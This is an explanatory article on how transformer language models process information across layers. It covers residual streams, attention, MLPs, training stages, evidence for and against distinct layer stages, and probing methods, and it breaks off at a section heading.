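# How language models process information from layer to layer, and which mechanisms different tasks need

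## How a language model turns text into a prediction

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Chatbots write whole answers by repeatedly running the network, picking a word or fragment according to the probabilities, and adding it to the text. Almost all current models are transformers, a design from 2017 that passes the text through a stack of similar layers, often several dozen.

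Training sets a language model's billions of numerical weights. Nobody programs what each layer does, so researchers have to work out how the trained network processes text, a field called interpretability. One of its standard test cases is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, answered a version of this prompt with "Austin". A person would probably reach that answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The prompt never mentions Texas and the model produces no text before its answer, so any intermediate step has to happen inside the layers.

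### Tokens and embeddings

A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters from a fixed list. The list for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a pair of open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has about 128,000 entries. The network gives a probability for each token given all the tokens before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole text:

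P(t1, …, tn) = P(t1) × P(t2 | t1) × … × P(tn | t1, …, tn−1)

Suppose the tokeniser makes one token of each word. The Dallas prompt then has eight, with "Dallas" in seventh place and "is" in eighth.

The network next looks up each token in a table with one row of numbers per vocabulary entry. This row is a vector called the token's embedding, and it has 7,168 numbers in the larger DeepSeek-V4 model. At this point the vector for "Dallas" is the same as in any other text containing that token. The vector for "is" contains no information about cities, although the network will later have to compute its answer from the vector at that position.

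### The residual stream

Each layer changes the vector at each position by adding to it. It does so twice, once through its attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and once through its MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the step out in a form equivalent to this:

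a = attention(norm(h))

m = MLP(norm(h + a))

h_next = h + a + m

Here h is the vector that enters the layer, and "norm" rescales a vector to a standard size, which keeps training stable. The MLP runs second, so it can use the result of the same layer's attention.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but carries information between layers. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative, so layer 40 can directly read what layer 3 added. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have added to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1. Many properties of the text must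 therefore share the same numbers, and a concept such as "Texas" probably won't have its own number in the vector.

Some of the newest models no longer use the plain sum. DeepSeek-V4 keeps four parallel vectors per token. Each layer takes a weighted mix of the four as its input and distributes its output back over them, while a separate matrix, constrained so that it cannot inflate the signal, mixes the four among themselves. According to Kimi (2026), the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 retrieves earlier layers' outputs selectively instead of accumulating them uniformly. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, puts the overhead at about 4% in training and 2% in use. An early output can then weigh heavily in one layer and hardly at all in the next, so we can no longer assume that an output stays once it has been added. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models that Csordás and colleagues studied all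 use the plain sum.

### Attention heads

An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. It starts by computing three smaller vectors at each position, named the query, the key and the value, each by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix of learned weights. To update position i, the head compares the query at i with the key at every position j up to and including i. It turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and then sums the values with those weights:

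weight(i, j) = softmax over j ≤ i of (query_i · key_j / √d)

output_i = (sum over j ≤ i of weight(i, j) × value_j) × W_O

The softmax function turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one, d is the length of the key vectors, and the matrix W_O maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that the calculation has two separable parts. The queries and keys determine where the head copies from, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies. For example, a head at "is" might have a query that matches place names, and so put nearly all its weight on "Dallas", while its value matrix passes on only one fact about the city.

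The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 128 such heads per layer. Comparing every position with every earlier one takes a lot of computation in long texts, so designers have started to limit these comparisons. According to Raschka, 24 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3.1 Pro, the November 2026 successor to K3, use a learned index to select at most 2,048 positions for each query to attend to. An eight-word prompt is too short to reach that limit.

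The condition j ≤ i means that a position can receive information only from itself and positions to its left. The vector at "capital", the second word, is therefore the same whether the sentence goes on to mention Dallas or Munich.

### MLPs

The MLP multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix:

MLP(x) = g(x W_in) W_out

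The numbers in the middle are the activations of the MLP's neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interpretation of the formula as a kind of memory. Each column of W_in is a pattern, and the neuron's activation measures how well the current vector matches it. When they match, the neuron adds the corresponding row of W_out to the stream. A neuron that responds to Texan cities could add a "Texas" direction to the vector at "Dallas". Real neurons are rarely so specific, and many respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

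Large models now often split the MLP into many smaller ones, called experts, and use only a few for each token. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 384 experts in each layer and activates six of them per token, plus one that every token shares. It therefore uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. Different tokens can use different experts, so "Dallas" and "is" may well pass through different weights in the same layer.

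### From the last vector to a word

After the top layer, the network multiplies the vector at the last position by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, per vocabulary entry. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In the Dallas prompt, the last position is "is", and "Austin" is the most probable next token if its logit is the highest.

In a model with the plain update rule, the last vector is the sum of the embedding and everything the heads and MLPs added. Researchers can therefore split the logit for "Austin" into one contribution per component, provided they treat the final rescaling as a fixed factor. These contributions include only each component's direct effect on the logit. A head that copies information about "Dallas" to the last position may contribute nothing directly to the logit for "Austin" but still supply the information that a later MLP uses to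 raise it.

Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers, which only embeds a token and unembeds it. Such a model can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Given the Dallas prompt, it would predict whatever usually follows "is", so any improvement on that guess, such as "Austin", must come from the layers.

### Two directions of processing

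Information in a transformer moves up from layer to layer at each position, and right from earlier positions to later ones when an attention head copies it. Within one run of the network, it never moves down to an earlier layer or left to an earlier position.

The attention heads in a layer read only the vectors that enter that layer. If the network computes a result at "Dallas" in layer 50, it can use that result at "is" only from layer 51 onwards. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps can build on one another in a single run, as Csordás and colleagues note.

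A model can get around this limit by generating text. Each token it produces becomes the next position's input embedding and passes through all the layers. A result that first appeared near the top is then available from layer 1, provided the model wrote it down. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, far less than the vector of thousands of numbers that produced it. Later tokens cannot change the vectors at earlier positions, so the software stores those vectors' keys and values instead of recomputing them, and later positions continue to attend to them at the same layers as before.

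In two experiments, lower layers did more of the computation that later positions use than higher layers did. A description of what a layer does is therefore incomplete without the position. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, took 100 web documents, cut each to 128 tokens, and used gradients to estimate how much every MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, contributed to each next-token prediction. In the bottom layer, the neuron with the largest contribution was at an earlier position than the prediction more than half the time. In higher layers, it was more often at the same position. Csordás and colleagues tested the larger Llama 3.1 70B by skipping a layer for all tokens up to some point in a maths problem and looking for changes after that point. Skipping layers in the upper half barely affected later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top, though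 the same layers mattered for the token the model was predicting at the time. This experiment used only ten problems.

### Stages of training

"Stages" can also mean the parts of a model's training, which takes weeks or months. Each of these stages changes the model's weights, whereas processing a prompt takes a moment and leaves them unchanged.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model processes an enormous body of text, and at each position the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere (*Olmo 3*, 2025) pretrained Olmo 3, a fully open family of models, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model was pretrained on 33 trillion. Olmo 3 was then trained on a further 100 billion tokens of selected material,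 with an emphasis on mathematics, code and question answering.

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same objective but trains the model on pairs of prompts and good responses. The responses come from people or other models. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that this training teaches the model to follow instructions and format its answers well.

In reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, the model writes its own responses, a scorer rates them, and the algorithm changes the weights so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The scorer can be a second network trained on human preferences or, for tasks with checkable answers, a fixed rule, such as checking whether the final number is right. The method needs no example answers, so it can reward reasoning that nobody wrote for the model to copy.

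Actual training recipes are more complicated than this sequence. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 had an extra stage between supervised fine-tuning and RL, in which it trained on pairs of better and worse responses. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, each with supervised fine-tuning followed by RL, and then trained a single model to reproduce the specialists' output probabilities. DeepSeek-V4 is harder to use for studying the effects of RL because it learned partly by imitating models that went through RL.

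The term "base model" often means a model fresh from pretraining, but in a study of fine-tuning it means the model just before that fine-tuning, which may already have had several rounds of other training. Ettinger and colleagues released versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from pretraining to RL, so that others could study RL without the stages in between. Even these versions had already been trained on some instructions and written-out reasoning, which the team deliberately included in the last part of the pretraining data.

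### What the Dallas prompt leaves open

To complete the Dallas prompt correctly, the model must predict "Austin" at "is". The embedding of "is" contains no information about Dallas, so the architecture requires at least one attention head to move information from the seventh position to the eighth. The architecture doesn't determine what that information is. It could be the identity of the city, with the state and the capital still to be worked out at "is". It could also be "Texas", or even "Austin", because the words "capital of the state containing" all come before "Dallas", so all the information needed to work out the answer is already available at "Dallas".

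*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a hundred prompts of the same form, half about American states and half about other countries. Each leaves the middle term unstated, such as Germany in a prompt that names Munich and has Berlin as its answer. Arora, Wu and colleagues studied the same kind of question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026).

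Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to test what information is present at each layer. A probe may well detect "Texas" in the vector at "Dallas". But at that position the network is also predicting the next word, which in ordinary text is often "Texas". The vector could encode "Texas" for that reason alone, in which case the information would play no part in the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues raise the possibility that the model has met a similar sentence in training and memorised its ending. They found that the model used both an intermediate step, Texas, and a shortcut. Researchers try to tell such cases apart by interfering with the network while it runs. Ablating a component means removing its output, or replacing it with something uninformative such as its average over many texts, and checking what the model can no longer do. Patching an activation, which is any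 value the network computes along the way, means copying it from a run on one text into a run on another and measuring how the output changes. Replacing the vector at "Dallas" with the one from a prompt about Oakland, before the first layer, has the same effect as changing the word in the prompt. The same patch at a later layer may have no effect if the vector at "is" already contains the information it needs from "Dallas".

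If a model still predicts "Austin" after a component is ablated, the component may still have contributed, since Ferrando and colleagues describe cases in which later components compensate for the damage. An ablation that destroys the answer shows that this trained network needed the component on this prompt, but another network might do the same job with different parts. Any transformer, however, needs to transfer some information from "Dallas" to "is", because otherwise it would give the same answer for Dallas as for Anchorage.

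## Whether layers form distinct stages

To complete the Dallas prompt, a model has to recognise a city, connect it to a state and a capital, and give one word the highest score. It might do these jobs one after another, in separate stages. Researchers use "stage" to mean a run of consecutive layers that does a distinct kind of work.

Nobody can directly observe what kind of work a layer does, so researchers use three criteria to divide layers into stages. Under the damage criterion, two layers belong to different stages if deleting one harms the output differently from deleting the other. Under the geometry criterion, a new stage begins where the arrangement of the vectors changes, for example where the vectors for many texts start to spread over more dimensions. Under the work criterion, a new stage begins where the components start doing something else, for example where attention heads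 begin to copy from further back, after heads in earlier layers mostly copied from neighbouring words.

The criteria can give conflicting results. Two layers can do different jobs and still be equally harmless to delete, if later layers make up for either loss. Geometry can also be a poor guide to what matters for the output. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) found that two of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, captured 90% of the variation in the residual stream after an early layer. But when Salfati kept only the 64 directions with the most variation, which held about 99% of the total, the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 47 to 524. A large change in geometry may therefore involve directions that hardly affect the output, while the directions that matter stay the same.

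### The four-stage hypothesis

The best-known proposal comes from Lad, Lee and colleagues in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024, revised 2025). They altered trained models one place at a time, without retraining. They deleted a layer by setting its output to zero, which left the residual stream unchanged, and swapped two adjacent layers by running the later one first. They then measured how often the altered model's top-ranked word matched the original's, and calculated the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ.

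The team used sixteen models from five families: four GPT-2, four Pythia, three Phi, three Qwen 2.5 and two Llama 3.2. They range from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, so even the largest is small by current standards. The main deletion and swap measurements cover the GPT-2 and Pythia models. The team also ran three standard benchmarks on altered versions of all sixteen models and saw a similar trend.

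Models with one layer deleted or two layers swapped kept 72 to 95% of their original top predictions. That range almost certainly excludes changes to the first layer, because deleting or swapping it severely damaged every model, spreading the predictions thinly over many words. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, though the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Deleting a middle layer did little harm, and swapping two middle layers did even less.

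The damage criterion alone divides the layers into a fragile beginning, a robust middle and, in many models, a fragile end. Lad and colleagues get four stages by adding evidence about what the layers do.

They call the first stage detokenization, in which the model joins fragments into words and words into names. Early layers attend mostly to the nearest tokens, and attention spreads out with depth. In Pythia 2.8B, they found an early head that joins up words such as "refurbishments", which the tokenizer had split into four pieces. At the last piece, the head attended most strongly to the first, but it did not do this for four unrelated tokens.

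In the next stage, feature engineering, the model computes what words mean in context. The team trained a classifier at each layer to detect whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. Its accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. In the middle layers, a lens, which maps an intermediate vector to word probabilities, still gave very uncertain predictions.

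Prediction ensembling starts around the midpoint of the model. Lad and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix to see which words the neuron promotes. Prediction neurons, which strongly promote a small set of words, appear from about halfway through the model and are most common roughly 85% of the way through. The team trained classifiers on the activations of 32 neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Classifiers that combined several prediction neurons did better than any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction.

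Near the top, neurons that lower the scores of particular words outnumber those that raise them. The team called this last stage residual sharpening. As a test, they ran blocks of five layers twice, and repeating blocks from the upper half made the final prediction more certain. The version published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, renames the stage "residual calibration", and its abstract calls the whole account a hypothesis, where the earlier text called it a "framework". The new name fits a separate result from *Calibration Across Layers* (2025), which found that several open models answering multiple-choice questions first settled on an answer and then adjusted their confidence in the upper layers.

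Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries are approximate and that several stages may share a layer. Their explanation of the first layer's importance also weakens the deletion evidence for detokenization. They treat the layer as an extension of the embedding and say that deleting it gives the rest of the network vectors unlike any it received in training. If so, the network would need the first layer whatever kind of work that layer did. The attention evidence is ambiguous too. Csordás and colleagues point out that later heads that attend less to the last five tokens may be collecting context from further away.

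### A change halfway up

Csordás and colleagues measured the size of each layer's output relative to the residual stream it is added to. In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the layers, dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. Some decline is expected, because the stream grows as outputs accumulate and a standard training penalty on large weights discourages later layers from producing proportionally larger outputs. But steady growth of the stream would probably make the ratio decline gradually rather than sharply.

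The direction of the updates changed at the same depth. Through much of the first half, layers added vectors that pointed partly against the stream, erasing some of it. From the middle onwards, layers mostly reinforced what the stream already contained.

To see which layers build on which, the team skipped one layer s and compared what each later layer l added with what it normally adds:

change(s, l) = ‖Δ_l − Δ'_l‖ / ‖Δ_l‖

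Here Δ_l is layer l's output in the normal run and Δ'_l its output after the skip. Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest change over all tokens and prompts, in case some layers matter only occasionally. Skipping a layer in the first half greatly changed the outputs of later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed them little but harmed the final prediction about as much as skipping one in the first half. The late layers therefore matter, but work largely independently of one another. Because these layers also had little effect on later tokens, the researchers concluded that the second half refines the current prediction and computes little that the model will reuse. Deletion tests that measure only the final output, as most of Lad and colleagues' do, would not reveal this difference between the halves. Csordás and colleagues repeated their main analyses on other Llama and Qwen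 models.

If layers work in sequence, harder problems should also need more of them. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score,

d = Σ l × e_l / Σ e_l

where e_l is the effect of skipping layer l on later tokens. The score rises when higher layers matter more. They computed it for maths problems of different difficulty and for questions that chain together different numbers of facts, with 20 examples per level. It did not rise with difficulty or with the number of facts. In a second test, on Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced one token's vector at a time with an uninformative average. In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network, and the numbers needed for later steps mattered no longer than the others.

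This result doesn't rule out deeper computation. The team measured the depth score on positions within the answers, and a worked maths solution already divides a hard problem into easy steps, so each token may need no extra depth. The Texas step that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku also shows that a model can chain two facts within a single run. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on maths problems, those models used more layers for later steps, so the transformer design allows deeper computation.

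### Phases in the geometry

Two studies from 2026 divide the layers at other points. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, looked for the depth at which a model switches from processing its input to computing its answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 144 prompts about which month comes a given number of months after another. At each layer, they computed the average vector for every month and used the differences between these averages as edits. For example, an edit might shift "January" towards "February" at the position of the starting month, or a predicted "May" towards "June" at the last position.

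Edits to the starting month changed the answer in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and edits at the last position changed it in roughly the last third. The switch was sharp, and prompts about weekdays and clock hours gave the same pattern. This may be weaker evidence for distinct stages than it seems. Changing the month has no effect once attention heads have copied it, as with a late patch at "Dallas". A handful of heads could therefore determine where the switch happens, even if the layers before and after it do the same kind of work.

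Haim and McNamee found a more gradual change in the geometry. Using Wikipedia text, they checked whether vectors that point in similar directions lead to similar predictions. For the full stops that ended each passage, this relationship strengthened steadily with depth. For ordinary words near the end, it appeared only around the later phase. The boundary is therefore less clear in the geometry than under intervention, although the two tests also used different text. In the late layers, rotating the last vector without changing its length redirected the prediction, whereas changing only its length did almost nothing.

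Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, propose three phases. They trained a lens for every layer of eight Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and found the directions in which each lens makes its largest corrections. The overlap between these directions from one layer to the next rises, levels off and then falls, which gives three phases that take up about 20%, 59% and 21% of the depth on average. In the first phase, the vectors spread over more dimensions. In the middle phase, the number of dimensions stays roughly stable while the likely next word gains a larger lead over the alternatives. In the final phase, the layers add much larger updates in fewer directions.

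The procedure Lombardo and colleagues used would find three phases in almost any curve of that shape. It searches for one bend in each half of the curve, so it always returns two boundaries. The curves are also smooth enough for simple single-peaked functions to fit them well, and the lens's accuracy rises steadily through both boundaries. Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They did not test whether interfering with the model has different effects in different phases.

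Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* that models have a distinct middle stage, in which they turn particular words into abstract relations. They gave Qwen3-8B sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which share a pattern but no words. They trained a classifier on one set of words to recognise the pattern from what a layer adds to the residual stream, then tested it on the other set. The classifier worked best in the middle layers, where the identity of the visible word was harder to recover.

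Zhang and colleagues also found that the vectors occupied fewer dimensions in the same layers. *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024) summarises an earlier, opposite result from Emily Cheng and colleagues, who found that the number of dimensions peaks in the middle layers of five models and also connected this with abstraction. The two results may both be right, because the groups used different estimators and Zhang and colleagues took their vectors from models writing out maths solutions. If so, neither a rise nor a fall in dimensions can serve as a general sign of an abstraction stage.

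The shape of Zhang and colleagues' middle stage also depends on which components they include. Their score for how much components combine information changes gradually with depth when they count only the MLPs, but peaks more sharply when they add attention. They tested the score by removing attention heads from Gemma3-12B. Accuracy fell most when they removed the heads that scored highest for combining information, moderately when they removed random heads, and least when they removed the heads that mainly preserve information.

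### Different models, different patterns

If stages follow from how transformers work in general, different models should show similar ones. Salfati tested attention and MLPs separately in GPT-2 small by reducing the weights of one or the other to two bits each, which leaves only four possible values per weight. The damage, in KL divergence from the intact model, was:

| Layers (counting from 0) | Attention damaged | MLP damaged |
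|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| 2–4 | 0.2–0.3 | 0.3–2.1 |
| 5–9 | 0.09–0.26 | 0.09–0.29 |
| 11 | 0.80 | 0.18 |

Salfati also describes four phases: building context, constructing features, refining, and assembling the prediction. The early phases resemble Lad and colleagues' early stages, but the endings differ. Lad and colleagues base their last stage on neurons in the MLPs, whereas in Salfati's results, damaging attention in the last layer did over four times as much harm as damaging the MLP. The table includes only one small model, so it's hard to know how much weight to give this difference.

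In another test, Salfati measured how well a single matrix could reproduce what each layer adds, with 1 meaning a perfect fit. In Mistral 7B the fit rose from 0.17 in the first layer to 0.58 in the middle and 0.93 in the last. This suggests that the early layers do more complicated processing and the late ones make simple adjustments. In GPT-2 small, however, the fit was about 0.95 at every depth, so the test doesn't separate that model's early layers from its late ones.

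In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 small, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Gemma-2 2B on simple logic questions. Unlike Lad and colleagues' "layer swap", theirs replaced the whole residual stream after one layer with the stream after another, which amounts to skipping the layers in between or running them twice. The middle layers of GPT-2 and Gemma could not easily replace other layers, while DeepSeek's layers were more interchangeable.

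Layers were harder to replace when the question involved an "if … then" rule than an "all … are" rule. Patching in a different conclusion for the "if … then" rule changed GPT-2 small's answer as intended about 50% of the time at the first layer but only about 5% by layer 6. For "all … are" rules, patching in a different predicate still worked about 40% of the time or more at every layer in all three models. These results suggest that the same model can finish using one kind of rule by the middle layers and continue using another through the last layer, so a single set of stage boundaries may not fit every task.

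### Why training might produce stages

The architecture doesn't assign different kinds of work to different layers, so any stages have to come from training. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, used an artificial grammar to study how this could happen. The grammar has an alphabet of eight symbols and three levels of rules, each of which expands a symbol into two or three others. A transformer is given only the finished strings and has to predict the last symbol. Even a restricted version of the grammar allows about 10^16 strings, so the model can't memorise them.

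The best possible method for this task has two passes. The inside pass works up from the visible symbols and calculates which hidden symbols could have produced each stretch of the string. Many stretches are ambiguous, so the outside pass then works back down, using the surrounding context to rule out false candidates and predict the missing symbol.

During training, the model's error fell in steps. Parley could calculate the error at each step in advance from the grammar, as the error of a model that has learned the structure up to a certain level. Early on, the model used only the last two or three symbols and only its first few layers. Later, the most abstract information appeared in the middle layers, and the upper half of the layers refined the prediction.

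This is a reason to expect a network to build up hidden structure and then turn it into a prediction. It also fits the two halves of Llama 3.1 better than it fits four stages. But Parley's grammar has built-in levels, and the models learned to predict only the last symbol of each string. A language model predicts at every position, from text with a much less regular structure.

### From measurements to stages

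The argument for distinct stages starts from the premise that layers at different depths behave differently. The studies above support this premise well, despite exceptions such as the even fit in GPT-2 small. But the premise would also hold if behavior changed smoothly from the first layer to the last, without distinct stages.

The argument therefore also depends on the changes being abrupt, and the evidence for this is mixed. The drop in Llama 3.1 70B and the switch in the month prompts are abrupt, but attention spreads gradually, and the accuracy of the lenses and the MLP-only scores also change gradually.

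If the boundaries are properties of the network rather than of one measurement method, different measurements should also change at the same depth. The best evidence for this is from Llama 3.1 70B, where the size of the updates, their direction and their influence on later tokens all change near the middle. Different studies agree less well. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, Csordás and colleagues found that the input tokens stop mattering around halfway through the layers, while Haim and McNamee could still change the answer by editing the input as late as about two-thirds of the way through. The studies used different prompts, which might explain the gap, but if so, the boundary depends on the task.

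Finally, the layers between two boundaries must all do a kind of work that neighbouring layers don't. This is the weakest premise, because most of the studies infer the work from geometry or from counts of neurons. The evidence is better for two stages, building up information and refining a prediction, than for four, because tests of how layers depend on one another support only the two-stage division.

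The rival view is that the layers gradually refine one prediction and are largely interchangeable. In its strongest version, the first and last layers are exceptions, because every later layer has been trained to work with the first layer's output and the unembedding matrix is applied directly to the last layer's output. Training adjusts all the layers in between to reduce the same prediction error, and each layer's output is added directly to the sum from which the network makes its prediction. Lad and colleagues themselves use this view to explain the robustness of the middle layers. They say the network behaves like many shallow paths running in parallel, so it can lose one and still work. Differences between layers at different depths might then arise only because later layers start from a better guess.

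Gradual refinement explains why swaps do so little harm and why the late layers barely depend on one another. It fits the first half of Llama 3.1 less well, because layers there do build on one another. Also, a model that can spare any one layer may not be able to spare several. When Salfati replaced the last layer of Mistral 7B with a linear map, perplexity rose by only 1.71, but five such replacements raised it by 151. Csordás and colleagues note that earlier studies of skipping and reordering layers consistently found models to be generally robust except on maths, where one would expect the order of steps to matter.

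The two readings predict different effects from moving a layer. If stages are real, moving a layer into another stage should do much more harm than moving it the same distance within its own. Under gradual refinement, only the distance should matter. Swapping neighbouring layers is a weak test because neighbours should be similar under either reading, except at a stage boundary. Lad and colleagues describe the whole middle of the model as robust and report no jump in damage between the feature engineering and prediction ensembling stages, which counts slightly against a sharp boundary there. Chauhan and colleagues' substitutions cover longer distances, but they also change how many layers the vector passes through.

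The readings also differ about deeper models. Gradual refinement suggests that a deeper model does the same work in smaller steps. Csordás and colleagues found signs of this when they trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the 14B model, and the best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. Lombardo and colleagues found that, in the same model family, the middle phase takes up almost all the extra layers while the first and last phases stay nearly the same length. If all phases stretched equally, a six-layer final phase in a 28-layer model would grow to about ten layers in a 48-layer model, whereas it would stay at six if only the middle grew. That four-layer difference could be hard to see in the broad diagonal pattern of layer matches, so the two results may be compatible.

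Most of these measurements average over many tokens, which could make stages look more gradual than they are. If every token changed sharply but at its own depth, the average over a million tokens would be a smooth curve. There is some evidence that tokens differ in this way. Salfati trained a separate prediction head halfway up Mistral 7B, and its top word matched the full model's for 30% of tokens. Another head, five-sixths of the way up, matched it for 49%. If each token had its own boundary, one would expect the sharp switch seen on month prompts that all have the same form and the gradual change seen on varied Wikipedia text, but none of these studies measured the boundary token by token.

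## What it means for a layer to represent something

The Dallas prompt and the model's weights together determine every vector the network will compute. Anyone with the prompt, the weights and enough time could work out the answer before the first layer had run. In the standard mathematical sense of information, which goes back to Claude Shannon, the top layer therefore contains nothing about Texas or Austin that the eight embeddings didn't already contain. The data processing inequality states this in general. For any function t,

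I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I(X; Y) is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Each layer computes a function of the layer below, so information can survive the trip upwards or get lost, but it can't grow. (This applies to all positions taken together. A single position can gain information, because attention heads copy it in from elsewhere.)

So Shannon information can't measure the progress a model clearly makes through its layers. To say that a model has computed "Texas" by layer 20, we need a kind of information that computation can increase.

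### Information for a limited reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin with encrypted messages. By Shannon's measure, an intercepted message can reveal as much about an opponent's plans as the plain text would, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. For any real reader, the plain text is far more useful. Their alternative, V-information, allows only readers from a chosen set V:

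H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any reader f in V can achieve

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that reader f gives to the true value y after receiving x. Suppose half of a set of prompts name Texan cities and half name Californian ones. Without the vector, the best a reader can do is give each state a probability of 50%, for a loss of 1 bit per prompt. If the best reader in V always gives the correct state 90% after receiving the vector, the loss falls to −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. The vector then has about 0.85 bits of V-information about the state.

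If V includes every possible function, V-information equals Shannon information. For smaller sets, the data processing inequality no longer holds, so processing can increase V-information, as decrypting a message does. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that such processing makes existing information more usable without creating new information. A layer that derives Texas from Dallas likewise makes existing information more usable.

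A workable definition is that a layer represents a property, at given positions and for a given set of readers, if the best of those readers predicts the property better with the layer's vectors at those positions than without them. This definition doesn't require the network to use the property.

### Probes and control tasks

The most common choice of reader is a linear probe. To test whether layer 20 represents the state a city is in, a researcher runs the model on many texts that mention cities, saves the layer-20 vector h at each city, and labels it with the right state. The probe computes

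softmax(A h + b)

which gives one probability per state. Training adjusts A and b to make the correct labels more probable, and leaves the language model unchanged. The probe's average −log probability on new examples then estimates H_V(Y | X), or slightly overestimates it if training missed the best probe.

The trouble is that the probe learns too. The vector at "Dallas" usually reveals which token it belongs to, so a probe could memorise from its own training labels that "Dallas" goes with Texas, even if the model had never connected the two. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this risk by giving every word a random label and keeping that label wherever the word occurs. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe has to memorise them. They define

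selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a probe predicts the correct state for 90 of 100 test mentions of cities. The researcher shuffles the labels, so that Dallas always counts as Ohio and Fresno as Texas, and trains a new probe of the same design. If the new probe gets 85 right, selectivity (the difference between the two probes' accuracies) is only 5 points, and memorising city labels could explain nearly all of the first result. If it gets 30 right, selectivity is 60 points, and the first probe probably relied on how the model arranges its representations of cities. When each word has one fixed label, as here, the researcher can also test the probe on cities missing from its training data.

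Hewitt and Liang ran their test on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 parts of speech as the labels. All figures are percentages, with selectivity in percentage points:

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

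The three probes are equally accurate, but the large nonlinear one learned random labels almost as well as real ones. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that memorising is easier on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

If that is right, control accuracy depends on the vectors as well as the probe, which makes selectivity harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem when control tasks ranked its own method least selective but another of its tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that control tasks are too unlike language. A real tagger has to use context to decide whether "love" is a noun or a verb, while in a control task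 "love" always has the same tag, so a lookup table is the best solution. I would therefore trust selectivity more for choosing between probes on one layer than for ranking layers. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. Memorising makes that message longer, so the probe doesn't need tuning for selectivity.

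### Three lenses

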